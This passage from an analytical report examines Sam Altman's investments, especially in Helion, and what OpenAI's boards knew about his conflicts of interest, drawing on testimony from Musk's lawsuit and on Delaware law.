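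Anyone who replaced Altman would bring their own investments. Taylor, one obvious candidate, has his own AI company, Sierra, and presumably owns a good deal of it. The other is Brockman, who already runs OpenAI day to day while Altman remains chief executive, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Verge.

Unlike Altman, Brockman has a financial stake in OpenAI, worth $30 billion, or about 3.5% of the company. If his interests in Altman's start-ups and family fund gave him, say, 1% of Helion, and OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, he would lose $3.5 million through OpenAI and gain only $1 million through Helion. This weakens the critics' concern that he might profit from decisions he makes in Altman's place, although he could still gain from a deal that raised Helion's value at little cost to OpenAI. Whether he would be a better chief executive is a much larger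 question, and OpenAI's staff revolted when the board removed Altman in 2023.

Selling the stakes is the only remedy that removes the conflict at its source while letting OpenAI keep both its chief executive and its choice of suppliers. Altman would bear the cost instead of OpenAI's shareholders. If he had to sell his $1.7 billion of Helion shares at a 20% discount, he would lose $340 million. He would need to find buyers for about a third of a company with no revenue, and JPMorgan would want to be repaid first if he had pledged those shares. Helion's other investors might also worry if its best-known backer left. Spreading the sale over two or three years, with Altman out of all dealings with Helion until he finished, would reduce these problems.

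Altman would not have to sell all his investments. Only a small minority of his companies are known to have dealt with OpenAI or discussed doing so, and he could keep his stakes in the rest until OpenAI wanted to do business with them. The rule would also have to cover his husband's holdings and Hydrazine's, or he could transfer his stakes to them.

If Altman put the $1.7 billion from Helion into OpenAI shares at the market price, he would own about 0.2% of the company. He would then lose a little money whenever OpenAI overpaid a supplier, and OpenAI's other shareholders would not have to give him anything.

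## What OpenAI's boards knew and what they did about it

As long as Altman keeps his outside investments, OpenAI relies on its directors to stop those investments from influencing its decisions. The directors can do that only if they know what he owns and feel free to refuse him. Two boards have had this job: the one that dismissed him in November 2023 and the one that took over when he returned.

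David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that the directors of a nonprofit do not manage it, but choose the chief executive, judge his work and may dismiss him if he is not advancing the mission. He thought it unacceptable for a chief executive to give directors incomplete or unreliable information. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on their version of the facts. Few people would dispute his general standard, but whether Altman met it is contested.

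### What the 2023 directors knew about his holdings

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were technology executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University.

OpenAI's boards knew that Altman was an investor. OpenAI's September 2016 application for tax exemption listed his founding of Hydrazine among his qualifications to be a director, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an anonymous digest of the court papers. Zilis testified that the board knew about Altman's stake in Helion when it considered buying the company's electricity.

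What the directors knew about his other companies is less clear. OpenAI chose Stripe to process its payments in March 2023. Musk's complaint, as Ithildin summarises it, alleges that Altman and Brockman both had significant stakes in Stripe at the time. It also alleges that companies controlled by Altman owned 15% of Humane, an AI device maker, more than either founder owned. Both Stripe and Humane appear on the court list, so Altman did have stakes in them, but the accounts of the trial don't say whether the 2023 board knew.

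The Journal reported that some of these directors felt unable to judge how Altman might profit from OpenAI's deals. That is compatible with Zilis's testimony, because the board may have heard about Helion only when a Helion deal was on its agenda. Directors who learn about stakes one deal at a time depend on the chief executive to notice and mention each overlap. With some 400 investments, Altman could miss an overlap by accident. If the company's lawyers had a full, current list, they could check each new supplier against it before talks began.

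The list would also have to give the size of each stake, because owning a third of Helion creates a far stronger conflict than owning 0.05% of Cerebras.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The biggest known gap in the 2023 board's knowledge concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. According to the allegations that Ithildin summarises, the fund raised about $175 million, and Microsoft has a significant interest in it.

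The OpenAI Startup Fund, like most venture-capital funds, is a limited partnership. The limited partners put in most of the money and have little say in how the fund invests it. A general partner makes the investment decisions, usually in return for a yearly fee and about a fifth of the profits. Altman controlled the general partner, though people would assume from the fund's name that OpenAI did.

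Directors apparently learned by chance that Altman owned the fund. A witness in Musk's lawsuit testified that D'Angelo went to a gathering where entrepreneurs and investors asked him about possible conflicts of interest. He then asked other directors how the fund worked. "In the resulting back-and-forth, we learned that Sam was the owner," the witness said, as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*. The "we" suggests that the witness was a director. But Rude Vulture doesn't name the witness or date the gathering, so its account should be read with some caution.

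Toner made a similar complaint under her own name on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the fund, according to *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024).

Altman testified that he held the general partner's position temporarily, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI shares and giving it to anyone else would have caused "adverse tax consequences", Lopatto and Field (2026) reported. He also said he had never received any money from the fund.

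That is a plausible reason for the arrangement. It means Altman got control of the fund because he had no OpenAI shares, and his lack of shares also made him look as if he had nothing to gain. "Temporarily" may understate how long the arrangement lasted, since the fund's management company dates from July 2021 and Altman gave up control in April 2024.

Altman may have had a right to some of the fund's profits even if he never received any money. If the fund had the usual terms and doubled its $175 million, the general partner would be due about $35 million of the profit, though it might not be paid for ten years. Only the partnership agreement could show whether Altman ever had that right.

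Controlling the fund gave Altman a conflict of interest, whether or not he acted on it, because he could choose which start-ups got its money and he owned parts of hundreds of start-ups. The testimony about the fund does not accuse him of using it to help those companies.

The tax explanation doesn't address Toner's complaint, which was about what the board knew. Altman could have explained the arrangement to the other directors in a short email. He may have thought of the fund as effectively OpenAI's and seen nothing to disclose, but directors can't check a chief executive's judgement if he alone decides which of his interests to disclose.

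### How much his investments had to do with his dismissal

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It said his lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", according to Fortune (2023). It gave no examples and did not mention his investments.

Toner and McCauley explained their actions at the May 2026 trial, in recorded testimony that Musk's lawyers selected. Toner said the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman. She described a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

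Piedmont Exedra reports that McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: his resistance to oversight, his lies, and what senior staff were telling the directors about him. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

Most of the specific examples are about products and safety. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that ChatGPT had come out. She said this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Local News Matters reported that she also testified that OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 in November 2023 without a review by its safety board, after Altman told the directors that it didn't need one. Zilis, who had left the board earlier that year, said the launch of ChatGPT was the first concern she raised about Altman, and Helion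 was another.

Altman's investments therefore seem to have been a minor reason for the dismissal. They mattered because the directors already doubted that he was telling them what they needed to know, and the Startup Fund gave them another reason to doubt it. Jin and Clark's claim that potential conflicts "contributed" fits this evidence. The reported excerpts contain very little testimony that the board dismissed Altman for hiding investments, even though Musk's lawyers had good reason to play such testimony to the jury because they were trying to show that he had enriched himself.

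Altman denies being dishonest. He testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why, Lopatto and Field report. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, kept returning to that phrase. Altman replied that he had "doubts that was the full reason" and that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Altman's lawyers called Molo's questioning "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in a legal brief quoted in Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*.

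Altman has conceded a little more outside court. Ronan Farrow, who investigated him for the New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, says in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that Altman attributes the complaints to a habit of pleasing people and avoiding conflict. Farrow says Altman admitted that this habit had caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career.

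The directors' change of mind is weak evidence that they had been wrong about Altman. Staff were threatening to resign, and Sutskever testified that he supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, also wanted Altman back, although she testified that he did not always tell the truth. She said the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted". Altman has a strong case on that point, and the lawyers who later reviewed the dismissal largely agreed with him.

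### The review and its missing report

After Altman's return, the board had three members: Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In a message to staff, published in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Taylor promised an independent review and better governance but did not mention conflicts of interest or Altman's investments.

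Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Leaving out D'Angelo made sense because the firm would be examining a decision he had helped make. According to Farrow, the departing directors had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving.

According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust. It found that the directors who dismissed him had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. But it also found that they had hurried, without making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.

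The summary also lists matters that did not lead to the dismissal: product safety and security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners. Meyer reports that OpenAI cited this list in May 2024 when it replied to Toner's podcast interview. The list leaves out Altman's own finances and his statements to the board, so it doesn't address what she said about the Startup Fund.

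It is harder to reconcile with her testimony about safety. The directors may have objected to getting wrong information about safety reviews without believing that a particular product was dangerous. The full findings might settle this, but OpenAI did not release them, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

There may be no written report to release. Farrow says he and Marantz confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasts this with the firm's investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which produced published reports hundreds of pages long. A company can have an ordinary legal reason to avoid a written report, since its opponents may obtain it in a lawsuit. But directors who join later then have no report to read.

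Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received the briefing. Farrow says a person with direct knowledge called that a lie, but acknowledges that Altman may have been misinformed. OpenAI's summary describes WilmerHale briefing Taylor and Summers but does not mention later directors.

If Farrow's source is right, most of the directors who now oversee Altman's conflicts have never heard the findings of the only outside investigation into his candour with the board. OpenAI could easily fix this by asking WilmerHale to brief them. According to Robertson and colleagues, Zilis testified that her biggest concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

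### The conflict policy and the audit committee

OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a whistleblower hotline and additional board committees on the day it published the summary. It also said, in a single line, that it was "strengthening" its conflict-of-interest policy.

The word implies that OpenAI already had a policy, but the announcement did not say what was wrong with it or what the board had changed. The board may have required Altman to list every holding, or it may only have added a question to a yearly form.

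The announcement named only one of the new committees, which deals with mission and strategy. Three months later, Taylor assured the Journal that the audit committee reviewed every conflict, and most of what outsiders know about its work on conflicts comes from that statement. The published part does not make clear whether the committee sees a conflict before talks begin or only before OpenAI signs, or whether it can block a deal or only advise.

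The published accounts of the trial in Musk's lawsuit quote Altman's definition of recusal but not the policy's. The lawsuit had seemed the most likely way for the policy to become public. Musk's lawyers put OpenAI's emails, deal terms and Brockman's private journal before the court.

In December 2026, two years and nine months after OpenAI announced the stronger policy, its wording is still not public. A nonprofit reports on its standard tax return whether it has a written conflict policy and how it enforces it, but does not have to attach the text. Not For Private Gain summarises OpenAI's terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware as requiring such policies without giving their text. The House Oversight Committee has not published any versions either.

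### Six steps of a sound process

Without the policy, outsiders can still compare what they know about OpenAI's decisions with what a careful board would do. Before buying from a company that its chief executive partly owns, such a board would find out what he owned and keep him out of the talks from the start. People with no stake in the deal would decide, using an outside expert's valuation. They would record what they did, and someone else would check it later.

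In the table, "shown" means that testimony or detailed reporting supports the claim that OpenAI took the step at least once. "Denied" means that someone with direct knowledge has said it did not.

| Step | At OpenAI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure of holdings | Shown for Helion; denied for the Startup Fund; unknown for most others | Zilis said the board knew about Helion; Toner said Altman did not tell it about the fund; Altman says he disclosed his conflicts fully |
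| Early recusal | Denied for Reddit and the first Helion proposal; unknown for Cerebras | Altman took part in the Reddit talks and asked the board to explore working with Helion |
| Independent deciders | Shown in part for Helion; unknown for Cerebras | Altman and Brockman did not vote on the electricity agreement that Zilis described |
| Outside valuation | Unknown | Staff reviewed the proposed investment in Helion, but no outside valuation is public |
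| Written record | Unknown for the deals; denied for the WilmerHale findings | No minutes on the deals are public; Farrow says the firm's briefings were oral |
| Later audit | Unknown | Taylor says the audit committee reviews conflicts, but it has published no results |

Much of the best evidence in the table comes from Zilis and so covers only the old board. For the new board, the public has Taylor's word, Altman's testimony and the Journal's report that Altman stayed out of the formal decision on investing in Helion. The many unknowns are not evidence of wrongdoing, because private companies have no general duty to publish their minutes or valuations, and most would leave the same gaps.

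Altman's own account is evidence that he did not recuse himself early. He does not claim to have stayed out of these deals from the beginning. By his account, it was enough that the board knew about his interest and had the final say.

Even OpenAI's minutes might not show what happened. Farrow says a director apparently wanted to vote against turning OpenAI into a for-profit business, but was recorded as abstaining after a lawyer at the meeting warned that a vote against could attract too much scrutiny. OpenAI disputes this. The vote did not concern Altman's investments, but if Farrow is right, an investigator would need to interview the directors as well as read their minutes.

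### Brockman's ties to Altman

Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office in 2017, when it was worth $10 million, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). At the trial, Brockman disclosed stakes in two Altman-backed start-ups, Helion and Cerebras. He owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy the company.

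Musk had learned about the family-office stake from Jared Birchall, who managed his money. Altman mentioned it to Birchall, who emailed Musk that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" and warned that Brockman might therefore have "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman said he wouldn't "say it quite like that".

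The timing looks bad. OpenAI's founders spent part of 2017 arguing over who would control a for-profit company, which Altman and Musk both wanted to run, and Altman was giving $10 million to a man whose support he needed. However, Altman told Musk's money manager about it, which he probably would not have done if it were a bribe.

Brockman's stake may also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and could not offer its staff shares, as start-ups do. Altman testified that he had donated $3.75 million to OpenAI at the beginning and given early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, Bloomberg reported. Brockman's stake may have been part, or even most, of that equity.

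But Altman's generosity created a potential conflict of interest that remains even though the reason for it has passed. If other early employees also received interests in his investments, some of them may now be evaluating deals with those companies. The names of any such employees and the size of their interests are not public. A conflict policy limited to directors and officers would not cover them.

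Money from the family office is unlikely to influence Brockman much today, because his OpenAI stake is worth about 3,000 times what Altman gave him in 2017. The financial tie mattered more in 2023, when both men sat on the six-member board that oversaw Altman. A majority required four votes, so if the two men voted together, the other four directors all had to agree before the board could act against Altman.

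Brockman lost his board seat when the board dismissed Altman, and only Altman rejoined, in March 2024. Brockman therefore no longer has a formal role in overseeing Altman. But he runs the company day to day, so the staff who compare suppliers and prepare recommendations for the board may report to him.

D'Angelo seems independent of Altman, whom he helped dismiss. According to the witness, he also asked the questions that revealed who owned the Startup Fund. But he is an investor in Cerebras, so he had his own conflict of interest when OpenAI became its customer. A board has to check whether a director has money in a deal as well as whether he is independent of Altman.

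OpenAI once classified Altman as an independent director, according to testimony in Rude Vulture. The witness found this "strange" because Altman was the chief executive. OpenAI no longer classifies him that way, but he still sits on the board that decides who runs the company. When Molo asked whether he would ever fire himself, Altman said he had "no current plans to do so".

The events of 2023 may also discourage directors from confronting Altman. Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss him, and both were off the board within days, while he got his job back. Zilis testified that this worried her. But refusing him a deal is much less drastic than dismissing him, and OpenAI did refuse to invest in Helion. The new directors may be willing to reject his proposals but very reluctant to remove him.

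### Did the problem ever go away?

Jin and Clark wrote that the new board pledged to fix the problem, "but it never went away". They meant both Altman's potential conflicts and how little the directors knew about them.

The previous board was right about the conflicts. Since the new board took over, OpenAI has signed contracts with Reddit, Helion and Cerebras while Altman owned shares in all three. Better disclosure could not have prevented these conflicts, because he would still have owned the shares.

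It is harder to say whether the directors are still uninformed. The new board has made some visible progress. Altman gave up the Startup Fund a month after OpenAI announced the stronger policy, although no public evidence connects the two. He has also left Helion's board. If Taylor's description is accurate, a committee now examines conflicts that the 2023 directors had to discover for themselves.

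The main evidence against the new board is the report, based on unnamed sources, that some directors did not know about Altman's talks with Stoke Space. This closely resembles what the 2023 directors complained about. But it is a single case, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other conflicts the audit committee has handled properly. The committee's records from before the talks began would show whether Altman had disclosed Hydrazine's stake in Stoke.

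## Who gained from OpenAI's dealings with Helion

Helion is the best test of the three views. Altman's stake in it makes up about two-fifths of his fortune, if Forbes's estimate is right, and he has answered questions about it under oath. OpenAI has signed agreements with Helion but has also refused it money, and outside investors have since set a new price for Helion's shares.

### What Helion is trying to build

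Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as happens in the sun. Conventional designs would use the heat to make steam and turn a turbine. Helion's machine instead shoots pulses of plasma (gas so hot it becomes charged) into each other and recovers electricity directly through magnetic forces, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. Troy Carter, a plasma physicist at UCLA, admires the idea but calls carrying it out a massive "if".

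Helion does not sell any power yet. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of its first plant, Orion, a 50-megawatt project now under construction in Washington state. The steelmaker Nucor agreed to develop a 500-megawatt plant with Helion.

Helion has a record of missing its own target dates. David Kirtley, its chief executive, said in 2014 that it could have a reactor running in three years. Helion later said that its prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate "net electricity", meaning that it would produce more electricity than it consumes, as soon as 2024. Polaris missed that date. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, compared versions of Helion's website and found that the company has since lowered the target to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine could meet the new target while using far more electricity than it produced.

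Helion has also stopped predicting that Orion will produce electricity by 2028. It now promises only "initial operations" that year on its website, and an executive acknowledged last summer that Orion would not reach full power before 2029 or 2030.

Some physicists doubt that Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, though he told Neuhauser he is on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion replies that it can recover the energy before the ions cool, and more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Helion co-founder John Slough left in 2018 after objecting to the company's choice of fuel.

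Helion may still prove the doubters wrong. Its Polaris machine has reached 150 million degrees Celsius and was the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium-tritium, the fuel Slough preferred. But OpenAI's right to buy Helion's electricity is worth something only if the reactors work, whereas Altman's shares in Helion gain value as soon as investors will pay more for them.

### From the first investment to the June 2026 round

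The Wall Street Journal reports that Altman got his first Helion shares in 2014, while Altman testified that he first invested in 2015. Both may be correct, because Helion's founders joined Y Combinator in 2014, when Altman ran it, and he could have had an indirect interest through the programme before he invested his own money.

Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and held the post for about eleven years. Kirtley has credited him with making the company "dream big". In 2021 Altman supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round. Helion was also due to receive another $1.8 billion if it met certain deadlines, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI reportedly in talks with Helion Energy*.

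Little or none of that conditional money seems to have arrived. Helion had raised $612 million by June 2024, and it raised $425 million in January 2025 and $465 million in June 2026. Those sums come to $1.5 billion, the total that Helion (2026) announced. The missing money may explain why Helion was running short of cash when Altman took it to OpenAI, despite the large sums it had been promised.

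Altman first raised the idea of a deal in late 2022, when he was running OpenAI and chairing Helion. He asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the fusion company. In 2023 he told the media firm StrictlyVC that Helion was "the other thing besides OpenAI I spend a lot of time on". That seems at odds with an OpenAI spokeswoman's assurance the same year that he spent only a small fraction of his time investing. Chairing a company is not quite the same as investing in it, but both take time away from OpenAI.

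The Journal reported in June 2024 that OpenAI and Helion were negotiating over electricity and that Altman had recused himself from the talks, according to Axios' *OpenAI in talks with local fusion startup Helion* (2024). The companies signed their first agreement that year.

On 28 January 2025 Helion (2025) announced that it had raised money at a valuation of $5.425 billion, listing Altman among the returning investors and SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 among the new ones. According to *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line*, Altman asked SoftBank to invest in this round while it was negotiating its $40 billion investment in OpenAI, well before he asked OpenAI itself to invest in Helion.

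SoftBank may have wanted the Helion shares anyway. Helion described the round as "oversubscribed", which would mean investors offered more money than it had planned to take. SoftBank also bought more shares in June 2026, after the $40 billion negotiation was over, but it was still a large investor in OpenAI and had reasons to stay on good terms with Altman. OpenAI would have lost something only if it gave SoftBank better terms in return for backing Helion. Records of the two negotiations could show whether anyone linked them.

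In 2026 Helion hoped to raise about $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI provide half of it at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. OpenAI declined but agreed in March to a second, larger arrangement for electricity. On 23 March Altman announced that he had left Helion's board because the two companies were starting to explore working together "at significant scale", Reuters reported. He had already held both jobs when the companies signed the 2024 agreement, but the deal now under discussion was much larger.

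Thrive Capital led the smaller round that followed in June, which valued Helion at $15.5 billion. In September, Helion added $35 million to the $465 million it had raised, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026).

### What each price did to Altman's stake

Altman's stake of about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025 was 30.6% of Helion's $5.4 billion valuation.

Helion's post-money valuation in June 2026 was $15.5 billion, including the $465 million that new investors had just put in. The earlier shareholders' stakes were therefore worth about $15 billion in total. If Altman neither bought nor sold shares, and Helion issued no other new ones, his 30.6% of that total was worth $4.6 billion.

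The table applies the same method to the price Altman proposed, assuming that the $35 billion was also a post-money figure and that Helion raised the full $1 billion.

| Price | Helion's valuation | Altman's stake on paper | Change from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 round | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion | None |
| June 2026 round | $15.5 billion | $4.6 billion | Up $2.9 billion |
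| Proposed to OpenAI in 2026 | $35 billion | $10.4 billion | Up $8.7 billion |

新智元, summarising the Journal's reporting in June, gives a lower estimate of $4.1 billion or more for Altman's stake, which would be about 27% of Helion. Helion may have issued shares to employees or others in the meantime, or the Journal may have chosen a cautious minimum. Either way, the round added at least $2.4 billion to Altman's wealth on paper.

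Altman might not have been able to sell his shares at that price. Thrive and the others bought a small part of Helion, and nobody has offered $4.6 billion for his stake. New investors in start-ups also usually get shares that are paid out first if the company is sold for a low price, so older shares can be worth less than what the new investors paid per share. Altman is not reported to have sold any of his.

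At a $35 billion valuation, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion. Altman's stake would have gained some $8.7 billion on paper, or more than $17 for every dollar OpenAI would have paid.

Judging by the price Thrive and the other investors paid in the June round, OpenAI might have overpaid by roughly $280 million. At that price, the shares that Altman wanted OpenAI to buy for $500 million would have cost about $220 million. Altman's 30.6% share of the overpayment would have been about $86 million. The rest of his $8.7 billion gain would have lasted only as long as other people accepted the $35 billion valuation.

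The June price may be wrong too. OpenAI's backing could have made Helion more valuable by giving it cash and a committed customer, so investors might have paid more. But Helion's valuation would have had to more than double for OpenAI to break even.

The proposal is therefore the strongest evidence for the critics' view that Altman's interests could lead OpenAI to make a bad investment, even though OpenAI rejected the proposal.

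### What OpenAI got

The most important missing fact about the electricity agreements is the price. No published account gives the amount OpenAI would pay per megawatt-hour or a formula for setting it.

Business Today reports that the March 2026 agreement lets OpenAI buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035, a thousand times the output of Orion. BusinessGhana's *Helion in talks with OpenAI* reports that Helion's reactors are meant to produce 50 megawatts each, so supplying OpenAI with 5 gigawatts by 2030 as 12.5% of Helion's output would take 800 reactors, with another 7,200 by 2035. Helion has yet to finish one of these reactors, and building 800 by the end of 2030 would mean finishing one about every two days from now on. Even if OpenAI took all of Helion's power, 5 gigawatts would require 100 reactors.

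OpenAI probably doesn't have to buy from Helion. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* describes the 2024 agreement as allowing purchases if Helion's technology succeeds, and 新智元 calls it non-binding. Business Today describes the second as a right to buy. In March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the talks covered only a basic framework, with many conditions unmet and no site chosen.

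No published account mentions a deposit or a minimum purchase, though the contracts aren't public. Without either, OpenAI would lose little if Helion failed, unless it had planned data centres around Helion's delivery dates.

If Helion succeeds, the value of the right depends on that missing price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that electricity sells for $60 a megawatt-hour in 2035 and OpenAI may buy Helion's for $40. Fifty gigawatts of plants running 90% of the time would produce about 394 million megawatt-hours a year, and OpenAI would save nearly $8 billion annually. If the agreement instead lets OpenAI buy at the market price, OpenAI saves nothing and gets only earlier access to the electricity than most other buyers.

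Helion benefits sooner, since it can already cite the agreement to investors. OpenAI could have asked for part of that gain as cheap shares, as it did with Cerebras, but no such right is known to be in the Helion agreements. A free 2% stake in Helion would have been worth about $300 million after the June round. OpenAI had less to bargain with than it did with Cerebras, because it was offering Helion only a possible customer rather than an order worth more than $20 billion. Still, someone negotiating purely for OpenAI should at least have asked, and the board's papers would show whether anyone did.

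On the public evidence, OpenAI has not lost money on Helion. Altman and Helion's other shareholders have already gained on paper, while any gain for OpenAI depends on fusion power, which no company has yet made commercially viable.

### Proposing a deal and approving it

Altman told the court that he had proposed and vouched for a deal with Helion, and also that he was "recused from it on both sides." These statements are consistent only because he defines recusal as staying out of the final decision.

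Most of the influence over a contract comes before the directors vote, when somebody has to suggest a supplier, choose when to raise it, and persuade busy people to consider it. When the directors vote, they are usually deciding whether to accept a single proposal.

OpenAI needed electricity, and a board starting from that need might have compared several suppliers. If it wanted fusion, it could have considered Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has agreed to sell Google 200 megawatts. The published testimony doesn't show whether the directors did this. Altman asked them to consider Helion specifically, and his leaving before the vote could not undo the effect of that request.

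After seven years as Helion's chairman, Altman knew far more about the company than anyone else at OpenAI, and the directors would have been foolish not to hear from him. But they could have treated him like any other supplier's chairman, by questioning him and having someone independent check his answers. They should have taken his assurance that the deal was good as the seller's opinion, even though he was also their own chief executive.

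The 2026 proposal raised the same problem more acutely, because Altman reportedly suggested both an amount and a price. The people who examined the proposal worked for him. Some employees were "unnerved" by it, according to a Journal report quoted by the House Oversight Committee.

Staff could also have affected the decision by avoiding the internal chat channel. If employees don't write down their doubts, the directors' file may contain the case for a deal and very little of the case against it. OpenAI rejected this proposal anyway, but it might have approved one at a more reasonable price with the same doubts unrecorded.

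Some evidence supports Altman's claim that he stayed out of the later stages. A person familiar with the March talks told Axios that Altman had recused himself from the discussions themselves, a stricter standard than the one he gave in court. In May he testified that he knew of the second agreement but not its details, which would be strange if he had been secretly directing the negotiations.

Whether Altman's stake influenced the March agreement may depend on who first suggested it. OpenAI's energy team may have asked for it to get a cheap claim on future power. Or executives who had just refused their boss $500 million may have looked for something smaller to offer Helion. In the second case, Altman's stake would have influenced the result even if he had stayed out of every meeting. Emails from the weeks around the refusal would probably show who suggested the agreement.

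### Two readings of the June round

Helion's valuation nearly tripled in seventeen months. The innocent explanation is that investors thought the company was worth more. Data centres had increased the demand for electricity, and in February Polaris had set its temperature record and produced measurable fusion with deuterium-tritium. Vince Hankes of Thrive praised Helion's "technical ambition, pace of execution, and commercial orientation".

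The make-up of the round supports this reading. The new investors included Lux Capital, Peak XV Partners and Bill Ford, the executive chairman of Ford Motor Company. They invested at less than half the valuation Altman had proposed to OpenAI, and Helion still raised almost twice as much as it had been seeking in April. Unlike the 2025 announcement, Helion's announcement of this round doesn't list Altman among the investors, so he doesn't appear to have helped set the price by buying shares.

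Critics can point out that Thrive, which led the round, is a major investor in OpenAI and, according to Business Today, closely associated with Altman. A firm that wants to keep buying OpenAI shares has a reason to please Altman by paying a high price for Helion. Helion had also missed its most important technical goal, and its biggest commercial news since the previous round was the agreement with OpenAI. On this reading, OpenAI refused to put cash into Helion, but its name on the agreement still helped raise Helion's value.

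Thrive was risking its own investors' money, so it is unlikely to have invested purely as a favour. But it could have believed in Helion and also counted on OpenAI as a customer. If a quarter of the increase in Helion's value came from the OpenAI agreement, Altman's share of that quarter would be about $730 million, even though OpenAI had bought no power and Thrive had done nothing improper.

Thrive's valuation of Helion would be the most useful evidence. Investment firms usually write a memo before committing this much money, and it might show what Thrive thought Helion was worth with and without OpenAI's business. A competing offer at a similar price from a firm with no OpenAI shares would strongly favour the innocent explanation, as would a list of investors showing that most of the $465 million came from such firms. Messages between Altman and Thrive that linked investing in Helion to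 a place in OpenAI's next funding round would be evidence of something much worse than a conflict of interest.

The US government plans to invest $175 million in Helion through a research programme at the Commerce Department (Stenlund, 2026, *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag*). The money would support work on semiconductors and power modules in return for a minority stake (EconoTimes, 2026, *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding*). The agreement was not yet final in October. If the government pays about the same price per share as Thrive did, the June valuation will look less like a favour to Altman, although Stenlund notes that some of Helion's backers have connections to President Trump.

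## What the law requires and what a stock-market listing would reveal

The emails and board papers that could settle the questions about Helion are private. Altman owes OpenAI legal duties even if those documents stay private, and a stock-market listing would require the company to publicly disclose some of his deals.

### The duty of loyalty

OpenAI Group is a Delaware company, so its officers and directors owe it a duty of loyalty under Delaware law. They must put the company's interests ahead of their own when they act for it. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a company shield its officers from damages for some careless mistakes, but not for disloyalty.

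A deal in which Altman has an interest does not automatically breach that duty. Under section 144, which Delaware's legislature rewrote in March 2025, a court can't undo such a deal or make him pay damages because of his interest if any one of these is true:

- Informed directors with no stake in the deal approved it, in good faith and without gross negligence.
- Informed shareholders with no stake in the deal voted for it.
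- The deal was fair to the company and its shareholders.

OpenAI would most likely rely on approval by its directors. Everyone on the board or deciding committee must know the material facts about Altman's interest. Since the 2025 amendment, those facts expressly include any part he played in starting, negotiating or approving the deal.

That wording helps Altman. The directors' approval can protect a deal even if an officer who partly owns the other company proposed and negotiated it, as long as the directors knew what he had done. Altman testified that the board asked him to join the Reddit talks. If the directors also knew how much of Reddit he owned, he may have done everything section 144 requires. Critics who think he should have stayed out of the talks are holding him to a stricter standard than Delaware law does.

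The protection fails if the directors didn't know enough. If Altman told them that he owned shares in a supplier but not that he had suggested the price, a court would probably treat his suggestion as a material fact. OpenAI would then have to show that the deal was fair.

The directors who approve a deal must also have no material interest in it, meaning a benefit large enough that it could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. D'Angelo's stake in Cerebras might qualify, depending on its size. A few thousand dollars of shares would hardly sway a wealthy technology executive, but tens of millions might. Even if his stake was material, the other directors could have approved the Cerebras contract without counting his vote.

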